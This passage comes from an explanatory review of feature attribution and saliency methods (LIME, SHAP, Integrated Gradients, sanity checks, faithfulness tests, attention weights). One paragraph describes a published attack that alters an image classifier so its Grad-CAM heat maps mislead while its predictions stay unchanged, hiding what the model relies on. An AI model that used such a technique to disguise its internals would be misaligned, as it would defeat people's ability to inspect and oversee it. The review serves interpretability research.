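$$\sum_z \pi(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z)\big)^2,$$

where $f(z)$ is the network's output for that combination and the weight $\pi(z)$ is larger for combinations closer to the original. It also limits the number of inputs with nonzero scores, so that people can read the explanation.

Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy. Among the highest-scoring words were "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. The classifier had learned a pattern that would be useless outside this data set, which no one could have seen from its accuracy alone.

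For the saturating function, LIME's scores depend on how it weights the four combinations of inputs. If all four count equally, each score is 0.5. If combinations close to (1, 1) count for much more, the scores approach 0, because the output is flat there. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a linear model may fit badly even near the input, and that patches cannot explain some behaviour, such as a classifier labelling all sepia photographs "retro".

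### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from a 1953 result in game theory about how to divide a team's earnings among its members. Suppose the members arrive one at a time in random order, and each is credited with the increase in earnings on their arrival. A member's Shapley value is the average of that credit over all possible orders. With inputs as the members and $v(S)$ as the output when only the inputs in the set $S$ are present, the contribution of input $i$ is

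$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big],$$

where $N$ is the set of all $n$ inputs. The fraction is the probability that exactly the inputs in $S$ arrive before $i$.

The saturating function's two inputs can be added in only two orders. If $x_1$ is added first, it raises the output from 0 to 1, and $x_2$ then changes nothing. In the other order, the contributions are reversed. Each input's average contribution is therefore 0.5.

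Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built their method SHAP on these values. Most networks cannot run with an input missing, so SHAP uses the expected output given the inputs that are present. They proved that Shapley values are the only scores of the same additive form as LIME's that have three properties:

- The scores, together with the constant $\phi_0$, add up to the output.
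- A missing input scores zero.
- If a model changes so that an input's effect grows or stays the same whatever else is present, its score does not fall.

The proof assumes that someone has already decided what the output is when inputs are missing.

Calculating Shapley values exactly is generally impractical for more than about 20 inputs, because each added input doubles the number of subsets. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's regression gives Shapley values if it uses a particular set of weights and doesn't limit the number of inputs. Their method, Kernel SHAP, estimates the values by fitting this regression to a sample of the subsets.

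### Why the methods disagree

| Method | Scores at (1, 1) | What the scores describe |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0 and 0 | The slope at the full input, extended back to zero |
| Relevance propagation (basic rule) | 0 and 0 | Each input's share of the signals sent forward |
| Removing one input | 0 and 0 | The loss of one input while the other stays |
| LIME | 0 to 0.5 each | The best linear fit to combinations of present and absent inputs |
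| DeepLIFT | 0.5 and 0.5 | Ratios of the changes between baseline and input |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.5 and 0.5 | The rise in output as both inputs grow together |
| Shapley values | 0.5 and 0.5 | The average effect of adding an input, over both orders |

All of these scores are calculated correctly, but they have different uses. The removal score of 0 is the right one for finding out whether removing $x_1$ would change the output, while dividing the credit for the output between the two inputs requires scores that add up to 1.

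Integrated Gradients and Shapley values can also disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$, the smaller of two inputs, at (1, 3) with a baseline of zero. Integrated Gradients gives $x_1$ the full contribution of 1, because $x_1$ is the smaller input all along the straight path from the baseline. Shapley values are calculated by switching the inputs from the baseline to their actual values one at a time. The first switch changes nothing and the second raises the output to 1, so each input gets 0.5 when averaged over both orders. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer to the other is somewhat subjective.

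Such disagreements are common in practice. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

### What each method takes for granted

A poorly chosen baseline can make the contributions misleading. If the baseline for the saturating function is (1, 0) instead of (0, 0), the output is already 1 at the start and Integrated Gradients gives both inputs zero. With a black baseline, a black pixel always scores zero because it is the same as the baseline. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, note that the method therefore fails to highlight the body of a black object. Alternatives include blurred images, random noise and an average over many baselines drawn from the data, but each has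 drawbacks. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues use an embedding of all zeros, which corresponds to no word. They argue that it works because training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings.

The scores from Integrated Gradients also depend on the path. Going from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and then to (1, 1) would give $x_1$ a contribution of 1 and $x_2$ nothing, and the total would still be right. Sundararajan and colleagues proved that the straight line is the only path that always gives equal scores to inputs with equal values and interchangeable roles. But a straight line may pass through inputs unlike anything in the training data. Wang and colleagues also point out that gradients from the flat part of the path can add considerably to the scores, even though the output hardly changes there. These contributions can cancel in the total and still leave noise on individual pixels.

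Removal methods need inputs that can be taken away without creating something unnatural. Covering part of a photograph with a grey square removes information but also adds a square, and either change could cause a drop in the output. Shapley values have the same problem when inputs are correlated, because filling in the missing inputs independently creates combinations that never occur.

Using the expected output given the present inputs avoids such combinations, but it can credit an input that the model doesn't use. Suppose $f = x_1$, and $x_2$ always equals $x_1$ in the data. Knowing either input then gives the same expected output, so each gets half the credit. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes an unresolved dispute over which choice is better. Janzing and colleagues prefer to fill in the inputs independently, arguing that the alternative confuses association with causation.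 Aas and colleagues object that this tests the model where it has no data. The first argument seems stronger if the goal is to learn what the model computes, because a score for an unused input describes the data rather than the model.

Giving each input a single number assumes that the output can reasonably be described as a sum of separate effects. The saturating function and the product $x_1 x_2$ are both 1 at (1, 1) and 0 at (0, 0), but either input alone is enough for the saturating function, while the product needs both. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values give each input 0.5 in both cases. Removing one input at a time does distinguish the functions, giving each input 0 for the saturating function and 1 for the product, but in neither case do the scores add up to the output.

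### Eight approximations of one function

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that eight popular methods do the same kind of thing. Each fits a linear model $g$ to the network $f$ on inputs near the one to be explained, $x_0$:

$$g^* = \arg\min_{g}\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\,\ell(f, g, x_0, \xi).$$

Here $\xi$ is a random change to $x_0$ and $\ell$ measures the mismatch between $f$ and $g$. The methods differ in their choice of $\xi$ and $\ell$.

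| Change to the input | Methods |
|---|---|
| Adding small random noise | Plain gradients, SmoothGrad, C-LIME (a variant of LIME) |
| Scaling the whole input down towards zero | Integrated Gradients, gradient times input |
| Switching inputs on or off | LIME, Kernel SHAP, occlusion |

The gradient methods match the slopes of $f$ and $g$, and the others match their outputs. Grad-CAM and DeepLIFT do not fit the scheme.

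Han and colleagues then prove that no explanation is best everywhere. However well a linear model fits the network on one set of changes, there is another set on which its worst error is at least $d$, the smallest worst-case error any linear model can achieve over all inputs. For inputs of 0 or 1, the saturating function is 0 at (0, 0) and 1 at the other three points. The gradient's linear model is a constant 1, which is right at those three points and off by 1 at (0, 0). The Shapley model, $0.5x_1 + 0.5x_2$, is right at (0, 0) and (1, 1) and off by 0.5 at the other two. Every linear model is off by at least 0.25 at one or more of the four points.

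The theorem means that a user has to decide which changes matter before looking for the best method. Some choices can still be better than others, since an explanation may fail only on changes nobody cares about.

An experiment by Han and colleagues shows how much depends on that decision. They trained a network to predict life expectancy from 20 measurements of a country, and used each method to explain its predictions for 100 test cases. They then altered the inputs that each method had ranked as least important, which should change the output little if the ranking is good. Integrated Gradients, gradient times input, LIME, Kernel SHAP and occlusion did best when the inputs were set to zero, but plain gradients and SmoothGrad did best when random noise was added instead. This kind of test therefore favours methods based on the same kind of change that the test makes to the inputs.

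They recommend plain gradients, SmoothGrad or C-LIME for continuous data, because these recover the weights of a linear model, while the other methods return each weight times its input. That advice suits someone who wants to know how the model responds to changes, but the weight times the input is the right answer for someone asking what each input contributed.

Even a well-chosen approximation may reveal little about the network as a whole. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) sets the minimal standard that an explanation should reveal something about the function being explained that the prediction alone does not. It argues that common methods meet this standard only if one can assume that the function is simple or changes little between nearby inputs.

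## Faithfulness: does the score describe the model?

A plausible explanation, one that looks right to people, may not be faithful to what the model computes, and a faithful one may look wrong. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) gives the example of a heat map that highlights a cat's ears, which leads viewers to conclude that the network recognises cats by their ears. That conclusion is safe only if the map is faithful, which viewers can't tell by looking at it.

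If saliency maps describe a model well, they should help people predict what it will do. Leavitt and Morcos cite two experiments that tested this. In one, Chandrasekaran and colleagues found that maps did not improve people's predictions of how a model would answer questions about images. In the other, Alqaraawi and colleagues found only a slight improvement. These results suggest that the maps do little to help people understand a model, but they don't show whether the maps were unfaithful or people misread faithful ones.

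A faithful score may also reveal little about the world. Suppose one sensor records a signal plus electrical hum, and a second records only the hum. The best model for recovering the signal subtracts the second reading from the first, which gives the second sensor a weight of −1 even though the hum has no statistical connection to the signal. *Explainable AI needs formalization* calls such an input a suppressor variable, and lists gradients, LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients among the methods that give suppressors nonzero scores. The score correctly describes the model, which does use the second sensor. It misleads only people who take it to mean that the second reading is related to the signal.

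### Agreement and validity

"What the model computes" is too vague to test. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, make it precise by tying faithfulness to a stated set of interventions, such as masking one word of a prompt. They require two things:

- **Agreement:** the scores predict the effect of every intervention in the set, to within a chosen tolerance.
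- **Validity:** the model's training covered the kind of altered input that the interventions produce.

If $\Delta\ell$ is the change in the logit when someone carries out the intervention, $\hat{\Delta}\ell$ is the change that the scores predict and $\xi$ is the tolerance, agreement means that

$$|\Delta\ell - \hat{\Delta}\ell| \le \xi.$$

By this definition, the same scores can be faithful for one set of interventions and unfaithful for another. At (1, 1), the saturating function $\min(x_1 + x_2, 1)$ has gradients of zero, which correctly predict that setting $x_1$ to 0 changes nothing. They also predict no change from setting both inputs to 0, but this lowers the output by 1. Integrated Gradients gives each input a score of 0.5, which correctly predicts the effect of setting both to 0 but overestimates the effect of setting only one to 0 by 0.5.

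Madsen and colleagues argue that gradients generally fail on agreement because people usually want to know what would happen if a word were absent, and ordinary training does nothing to make a model linear enough for a gradient to predict so large a change. They add that users may be unable to tell how linear a given model is. This last step seems weaker than the others, because anyone who can compute a gradient can also remove a few words, run the model again and compare. They object to removal methods such as occlusion and SHAP on validity grounds. If the model never saw inputs with missing parts during training, its output on them may show only how it handles strange inputs.

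### Deletion and insertion scores

The most common tests of faithfulness remove inputs and measure how the model's output changes. A deletion test removes inputs one at a time, highest-scoring first, and plots the output after each step. If the scores are faithful, the output should drop quickly. An insertion test starts from a baseline, such as a blurred image, and adds the inputs back in the same order, so the output should rise quickly. Researchers usually summarise each curve by the area under it. Two related measures for text are comprehensiveness, which is how much the output falls when the top-scoring words are removed, and sufficiency, which is how close the output stays to its original value when only those words remain.

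These tests don't require people to judge which words should matter, but they create unnatural inputs, as removal methods do. Deleting "capital" and "Dallas" from the Dallas prompt leaves "The of the state containing is", so the garbled text may cause part of any fall in the probability of "Austin". Which method scores best can also depend on the kind of removal, as Han and colleagues' experiment on life expectancy showed.

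Some researchers have tried to soften the removal. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, describe a pair of measures called Soft-NS and Soft-NC, which are versions of sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Both use the scores as probabilities. If word $i$ has a score $s_i$ between 0 and 1 and an embedding $x_i$, the sufficiency test replaces the embedding with

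$$x'_i = e_i x_i, \qquad e_i \sim \mathrm{Bernoulli}(s_i),$$

so it keeps the word with probability $s_i$ and otherwise sets its embedding to zero. The comprehensiveness test does the opposite and removes the word with probability $s_i$. Let $\Delta$ be the distance between the model's next-token probabilities before and after the change, and $\Delta_0$ the distance when every embedding is zero. Then

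$$\text{Soft-NS} = \frac{\max(0,\ \Delta_0 - \Delta_{\text{keep}})}{\Delta_0}, \qquad \text{Soft-NC} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{remove}}}{\Delta_0}.$$

Huang and Chan point out that a method can do well on these measures by giving every word a high score. Methods differ in the average size of their scores, and those with higher scores keep more words in the sufficiency test. Suppose one method scores the words of a four-word prompt 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and another scores every word 0.99. The first keeps 1.2 words on average and the second keeps 3.96. The second will get a nearly perfect sufficiency score although it has not distinguished between the words. It will probably do well on comprehensiveness too, because there it removes nearly every word.

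Their remedy is to raise all of a method's scores to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average becomes a fixed target $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi.$$

With a target of 0.5, the first method's scores become about 0.95, 0.35, 0.35 and 0.35, and the second's all become 0.5. Both keep two words on average, but the first nearly always keeps the word it ranked highest. Repeating the test for many values of $\pi$ shows whether a method concentrates the evidence in a few words or spreads it over many. Huang and Chan ran the corrected tests on two open language models, Llama and Mistral. A method they introduced in the same paper did well on comprehensiveness, but no method consistently led on sufficiency.

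The correction makes comparisons between methods fairer but leaves the inputs unnatural. Madsen and colleagues note that ordinary language models are never trained on zero embeddings, so even the soft tests may measure how the model reacts to strange inputs.

### Retraining, or training for removal

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Hooker, Erhan and colleagues dealt with unnatural inputs by retraining the network on them. They scored the pixels of every image in a data set, replaced the highest-scoring ones with the average colour, and trained a new network on the altered images. Because the new network was trained on such images, a drop in accuracy should mean that the missing pixels carried useful information. They repeated this with different fractions of the pixels on three large image collections, and compared each scoring method with choosing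 pixels at random.

Retraining made a large difference. A network retrained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, with a random 90% of pixels replaced still reached about 64% accuracy, compared with about 77% on intact images. Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation (a modified gradient method) did no better than random choice at finding the pixels whose removal hurt accuracy. Two methods that combine the maps of many noisy copies of an image did much better. One averages the squared gradients, and the other takes the variance of the gradients.

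The weakness of this test is that the retrained network is a different model. If two parts of an image are each enough to identify the object and the original network used only one, a faithful map would highlight that part. But a network retrained without it could learn to use the other part and lose no accuracy, so the faithful map would fail the test. The test therefore gives better evidence of where the information is in a data set than of how a particular network uses it.

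Madsen and colleagues instead train the original model to handle missing words. Their 8-billion-parameter model, Steerling-8B, learns to restore words that have been randomly replaced with a mask token. The mask comes to represent missing information, which makes it a more natural baseline than a zero embedding. They score a prompt using Integrated Gradients, starting from the mask's embedding. They argue that this path runs through states the model was trained on, but that is clearly true only of its two ends, because the model was trained on masks and words but not on the blends between them. Their four interpretability metrics all concern internal concepts, so they don't test whether the input scores predict the effect of masking a word.

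For the concepts themselves, agreement holds by design. Just before the output layer, the model rewrites its internal vector as a sum of vectors for named concepts, vectors for unnamed concepts and a remainder. The output layer is linear, so the logit of any token $y$ splits in the same way:

$$\ell_y = \sum_c \phi_c(y) + \rho(y),$$

where $\phi_c(y)$ is the contribution of concept $c$ and $\rho(y)$ is the remainder's. Taking one concept's vector out of the sum changes the logit by exactly $\phi_c(y)$. The concept's name can still be wrong or incomplete. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a vector labelled "sports" that also carries information about gender, in which case the number would be right and the description misleading.

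Steerling-8B reportedly scores within about 10% of the average for similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. So the approach is a viable option for people building a new model, but it can't be used to explain an existing one.

### Randomising the model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a test that keeps the input the same but replaces the model's weights with random numbers. The weights store what the network learned in training, so if a saliency map barely changes when they are replaced, it can't be showing what the network learned. They compared such maps to the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines the objects in a picture without using a trained model. Its output looks strikingly like some saliency maps and can seem just as convincing as an explanation.

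"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" randomised the weights of an image classifier called Inception v3 in 17 stages, from the output back to the input. It also tested smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the test because their maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation follows the ordinary gradient calculation but sets negative values to zero whenever it passes back through a ReLU, which produces cleaner pictures. Its maps barely changed however much of the network was randomised, so it failed.

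For gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, the result depended on how the maps were compared. After several stages of the network had been randomised, the outline of a bird was still visible, and the rankings of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. When the scores kept their signs, the correlation between the rankings dropped to zero almost at once. Both methods multiply by the input, so the bird's shape can show through even when the gradients are noise. In images of handwritten digits, where the background is zero, every background pixel scores zero whatever the network has learned.

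In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks until the networks had memorised more than 95% of them, so they could only guess on new images. Gradient maps changed a lot. Guided backpropagation maps changed somewhat but still marked most of the digit as positive evidence, and a viewer could easily have taken them for a sensible explanation.

Later work disputed what a failure on the first test means. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, noted that a picture of a digit contains only the digit. A random network may respond to the digit's outline, and a trained one should, so a good method could produce similar maps for both. They designed tasks in which correct maps for the two networks would differ. In one, each image contained a small photograph from each of two groups of classes, and only the photograph from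 the first group determined the label. They fine-tuned a network to about 77% accuracy on this task. Both plain gradients and guided backpropagation then highlighted only the relevant photograph, whereas the maps for a random network covered both. Whether guided backpropagation passes the test therefore depends on the task.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found a more direct conflict between two tests. Guided backpropagation and several versions of relevance propagation did worse than plain gradients when the researchers randomised the weights, but clearly better when they covered parts of the image and measured the effect on the output. Some of the researchers had helped invent relevance propagation, so they had a stake in the outcome, but anyone can check the two reasons the paper gives for the conflict.

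One is that the test rewards noise. It often measures the similarity of two maps $A$ and $B$ with an index that contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2},$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the maps, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C_2$ is a small constant. Two maps of pure noise have a covariance of about zero, which makes the factor close to zero. A method that ignored the model and printed random dots would therefore get an excellent result. Raw gradients are noisy, so part of their good performance may have this cause.

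The other reason is that randomising the top layers leaves much of the network intact. If the early layers do not respond to a patch of grass, no later layer can, and a faithful map will give the grass a low score before and after randomisation. Binder and colleagues saw this in an image network whose first 12 layers they left unchanged. In another network, whose skip connections carry activations past each layer, the class scores after randomising a single layer still correlated with the original scores, so a map that changed completely would be misleading.

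Both papers agree that an explanation should depend on the model. The check is still useful for catching a method that behaves like an edge detector, but a larger change in the map doesn't make a method better. Researchers have since applied the same idea to sparse autoencoders by comparing trained ones with random ones.

### Consistency in language models

Ding and Koehn (2021), in *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models*, measured plausibility and faithfulness separately. They used sentences in which grammar or gender suggests which word should matter. After "The bride examined the son for injuries because", a model that predicts a feminine pronoun should presumably rely more on "bride" than on "son", so a saliency method passed the plausibility test if it gave "bride" the higher score. If the model predicted a masculine pronoun, "son" had to score higher. Many things can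 influence the choice of a word, so they replaced the model's last layer with one that predicted only gender or number.

To test faithfulness, they made changes that should not affect how the model reaches its answer, and checked whether the scores stayed the same. One test swapped words for others of the same gender, such as "grandmother" for "aunt". The other replaced the model with a smaller one trained to imitate it. The table gives their results for the template-built gender sentences where the model predicted a feminine pronoun. An LSTM is an older kind of language model that reads text one word at a time.

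| Model | Method | Plausibility: share of cases passed | Correlation after swapping words | Correlation after swapping models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Plain gradient | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| | SmoothGrad | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| | Integrated Gradients | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.31 |
| LSTM | Plain gradient | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.08 |
| | SmoothGrad | 0.98 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| | Integrated Gradients | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.44 |

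SmoothGrad was nearly perfect on plausibility for the LSTM, but its scores had almost nothing in common with those for a model trained to imitate it. A researcher who checked only whether the highlighted words made sense would have missed this. The best method also differed between the two kinds of model. Ding and Koehn advise testing a method on the exact model one wants to explain.

But low consistency is hard to interpret. The transformer had 16 layers and its imitation had 4. Training the small model to copy the large one's outputs does not ensure that it computes them in the same way, and if it doesn't, faithful scores should differ between the two models. The same doubt applies to *Signal or noise*, a study of networks that classify heart recordings. Networks that differed only in the random seed used for training all performed well, but their attribution maps had an average correlation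 of just 0.52. The networks may have learned different, equally good solutions, in which case each map could be faithful to its own network and still be a poor guide to which parts of a heartbeat matter medically.

Plausibility tests can mislead because they assume that the model uses the cue a person would use. In one of Ding and Koehn's examples, a model correctly predicted a singular verb, and all three methods pointed to a singular noun that was not the subject. The methods might have been wrong, or the model might have got the right answer from the wrong noun.

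### Planting a known answer

To settle such cases, researchers need to know in advance what the model relies on. For *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2022) trained text classifiers after inserting artificial tokens into some of the training texts and making the label depend on them. In the simplest version, a single token determined the label. In harder versions, the label depended on two tokens appearing together or on their order. They confirmed that the classifier had learned the rule by testing it on texts where only the rule gave the right answer. A faithful method should then rank the inserted tokens highest.

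Some popular methods failed even with the simplest rule. On classifiers built on BERT, gradient times input, which many researchers preferred, often missed the planted tokens. Scoring each word by the length of its gradient vector, ignoring direction, worked very well on the same classifiers, although others had considered this method too crude.

Ding and Koehn had found the reverse in preliminary experiments, where scoring words by vector length did much worse than gradient times input. The results may differ because the two tests require different information. A method can find a planted token by measuring only how strongly each token influences the prediction. To rank "bride" above "son", it must also measure the direction of each word's influence, which vector length can't show because it has no sign.

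Planted shortcuts give the clearest ground truth of any of these tests, but only for the behaviour the researchers planted. A method that finds one decisive token may do much worse when a model combines weak evidence from fifty ordinary words.

### Can complete scores answer questions about behaviour?

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves a more general limit than experiments on particular models can show. It applies to methods that are complete, meaning the contributions add up to the change in output from the baseline, and linear, meaning the scores for a sum of models are the sums of their scores. Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties. The proof also assumes that the user wants to know how the model behaves near the input, has only the scores to go on, and can't rule out any model in a moderately rich class. Neural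 networks easily form such a class.

A model with one input shows how the argument works. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 1, and compare

$$f(x) = x \qquad \text{and} \qquad g(x) = \min(3x,\ 2 - x).$$

Both functions are 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so any complete method must give $x$ a score of 1 for both. But near the input, $f$ rises as $x$ increases and $g$ falls. Someone who concludes from the score that the output is rising will be right about $f$ and wrong about $g$. No rule for interpreting the score can do better, since the score is the same for both functions. Linearity extends the problem to models with many inputs, because one can add functions like these to a larger model and their scores add to the rest.

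The theorem shows that, in the worst case, complete and linear scores can do no better than random guessing on practical questions such as how income affects a predicted risk of loan default or whether an image classifier relies on a watermark. Bilodeau and colleagues report that this limit also appears in experiments with neural networks on real data, though the theorem does not show how often trained networks behave like $g$.

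Despite the theorem, dividing the output among the inputs is still a well-defined task, and 1 is the correct score for both functions. Gradients, which are not complete, correctly distinguish $f$ from $g$ for very small changes, with slopes of 1 and −1. A user who knows that the model is linear can also read its slopes from the scores. Another option is to skip the scores and run the model on altered inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this simple approach can outperform SHAP and Integrated Gradients. The computation it requires grows with the number of inputs and the size of the region to be checked.

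### Can gradients change while predictions stay the same?

Srinivas and Fleuret showed that adding the same function of the input to every logit changes the logits' gradients but none of the predictions. If we accept that two networks that always make the same predictions should get the same explanation, then logit gradients cannot explain those predictions.

*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) turns this into a working attack. It alters VGG19, a trained image classifier, so that all its logits depend strongly on the activations at one corner of the last pooling layer. The classifier's probabilities stay the same, but its Grad-CAM heat maps change radically. Methods that use larger changes in place of gradients, such as relevance propagation and DeepLIFT, have the same weakness. Someone could therefore hide what a classifier relies on by supplying a version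 with misleading heat maps, and no test of its predictions would reveal the change.

The premise about identical predictions can be disputed, because the altered classifier computes logits that depend on the corner, and the new heat map is faithful to those logits. It misleads only as an explanation of the probabilities, where the added function cancels out. Srinivas and Fleuret distinguish logit gradients from gradients of the loss, the training error computed after softmax. The added function doesn't change the loss for any input, so the loss gradients don't change either. Gradients of the probabilities, and of a difference between logits such as "Austin" minus "Sacramento", are unchanged for the same reason.

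## From images to generated text: which assumptions fail

Gradient saliency suits models that take continuous inputs, still work when parts of the input are missing, and give a single output. Image classifiers roughly fit this description. A language model reads tokens from a fixed list and writes an answer one prediction at a time, adding each prediction to the input for the next. Many language models also compute attention weights, which look like ready-made importance scores. Each of these differences caused its own problems when researchers applied the older methods to text.

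### Gradients on embeddings

Words are discrete, so a model's output has no derivative with respect to a word. But the model turns each word into an embedding, a list of numbers, and researchers can differentiate the output with respect to those numbers. Li, Chen and colleagues (2015) did this in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP* for networks that classify the sentiment of a sentence. They approximated the class score as a linear function of the embeddings, as Simonyan and colleagues had done for pixels. Each embedding had 60 dimensions, so each word had 60 gradients, and they drew the absolute values as one row of a heat map. For "I hate the movie", the row for "hate" stood out in all three of their networks.

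They also found a sentence for which the map was misleading. The simplest network correctly classified "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting" as very negative, yet its gradients were large only in the second clause. Given that clause alone, the network predicted positive sentiment with high confidence, so the first clause must have decided the result despite its small gradients. Saturation is one possible explanation. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, later called the linear approximation "overly strong" and instead measured the effect of erasing parts of the model's representations.

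Most users want one score per word. If $g_i$ is the gradient for word $i$ and $x_i$ is its embedding, the two common choices are the length (norm) of the gradient and its dot product with the embedding:

$$\|g_i\| \qquad \text{or} \qquad g_i \cdot x_i = \sum_d g_{id}\,x_{id}.$$

Suppose two words have the same gradient, (3, −4), but different embeddings, (2, 1) and (4, 3). The gradient's L1 norm, the sum of its absolute values, is 7 for both words. It measures how strongly the output responds when the embedding moves, whatever the direction. Gradient times input, summed over the dimensions, is the dot product of the gradient and the embedding, which is 2 for the first word and 0 for the second. It estimates how much the output would fall if the embedding shrank to zero.

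The choice between dot products and norms can decide whether a method passes a test. On Ding and Koehn's gender sentences, which were built from templates, SmoothGrad passed 99% of the transformer's cases with dot products but only 44% with norms, which are never negative.

Neither choice makes the small step meaningful. A vocabulary of 200,000 tokens is a set of 200,000 isolated points in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a tiny step from "Dallas" lands on none of them. To estimate the effect of replacing "Dallas" with "Houston", we have to extend the slope over the whole distance between the two embeddings:

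$$\Delta f \approx g_{\text{Dallas}} \cdot (e_{\text{Houston}} - e_{\text{Dallas}}).$$

A gradient predicts the effect of a larger change to the input only if the model is nearly linear between the original input and the changed one. Integrated Gradients samples more of the space between them but doesn't avoid the problem. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, notes that the method's straight path passes through points that match no real token, and cites two later versions in which a different path changes the scores.

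### Removing words

Deleting a word avoids points between words, but the result means little unless the model handles the shortened text sensibly. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, tested this by deleting the words that seemed to matter least. They defined a word's importance as the fall in the probability of the predicted answer $y$ when that word is missing:

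$$f(y \mid x) - f(y \mid x_{-i}).$$

They estimated the effect of deleting each word with the dot product of its gradient and embedding, which picked the same words for removal as actual deletion. They repeatedly removed the lowest-scoring word as long as the prediction stayed the same, and tried several deletion orders to find the shortest text.

One of their models answered questions about a passage. When asked "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", it gave the right answer with a confidence of 0.78. When the question was cut to the word "did", it gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91. Such results were typical. The table shows the average number of words left after shortening, and how well people did with the full and shortened texts. The last column shows the number of words left after a remedy that Feng and colleagues tried.

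| Task | Words left | People's accuracy, full text | People's accuracy, shortened text | Words left after the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage | 2.3 | 81% | 32% | 5.0 |
| Questions about an image | 2.3 | 76% | 41% | 2.9 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 1.5 | 76% | 28% | 2.2 |

The accuracy figures in the first row are F1 scores, which give credit for partly correct answers. Those in the last row cover only the cases where the sentence does follow.

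These results do not show that the scores were wrong. One passage said where two football teams had trained, and the question was "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" The word "Broncos" had the lowest score, so it was removed first. Without it, no person could tell which team the question meant, but the model still gave the right answer with a confidence of about 0.9. Feng and colleagues point out that the low score correctly reflected a fault in the model, which did not rely on a word it should have needed.

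The scores were less informative about later deletions. In another question, "advertisement" went from the most important word to the least important after one seemingly unimportant word was removed. A heat map for the full question does not predict such changes.

Feng and colleagues blame overconfidence. Ordinary training rewards a model for confident answers to real questions but never trains it to be less confident on fragments. To correct this, they trained the models further, rewarding them for spreading their probability over many answers when given a shortened text. Accuracy on normal text hardly changed, and more words remained after deletion, although the improvement was small for two of the three tasks. These were small models built for one task each, so the figures may not hold for large language models. The overconfidence explanation fits the validity condition of Madsen and colleagues,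 under which a removal test is sound only if training included inputs with parts removed.

Another approach is to replace the word instead of leaving a gap. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, average over everything that could have stood in its place. For a prompt $p$ and response $r$, the score of the token at position $\mu$ is

$$A_\mu = \log \frac{\Pr(r \mid p)}{\sum_v \Pr(v \mid \text{rest of } p)\,\Pr(r \mid p \text{ with } v \text{ at } \mu)}.$$

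The sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary, and Bayes' rule gives the weights from the model's next-token probabilities. If "Austin" has a probability of 0.8 after the Dallas prompt and 0.1 on average over the replacements, "Dallas" scores $\log 8 \approx 2.1$. Likely replacements get the most weight, so replacements that break the sentence have little influence. But the likely replacements include "Houston", for which "Austin" is still correct, so the score measures what "Dallas" adds to what the rest of the sentence already suggests, not the effect of having no city at all. The exact sum also takes far more computation than deleting the token.

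### The dispute over attention weights

Attention weights come free with every prediction, and many researchers presented them as explanations. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, challenged this practice. They mainly studied recurrent networks that read a text in both directions and produce a vector $h_t$ for each word. A single attention layer then combines the vectors, using weights $\alpha_t$, to make the prediction:

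$$\hat{y} = \sigma\Big(\theta \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t\Big).$$

Jain and Wallace argued that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance. For film reviews, the rank correlation between attention weights and gradients averaged 0.37, and the correlation with the effects of deleting words was about 0.3. For a task that sorted posts into hockey and baseball, both were about 0.1. When they used a simpler network that processed each word separately, the correlation with gradients rose to about 0.65 on both tasks. In a recurrent network, the hidden state $h_t$ also carries information from other words, so a large weight at one position does not necessarily mean that the word there is important.

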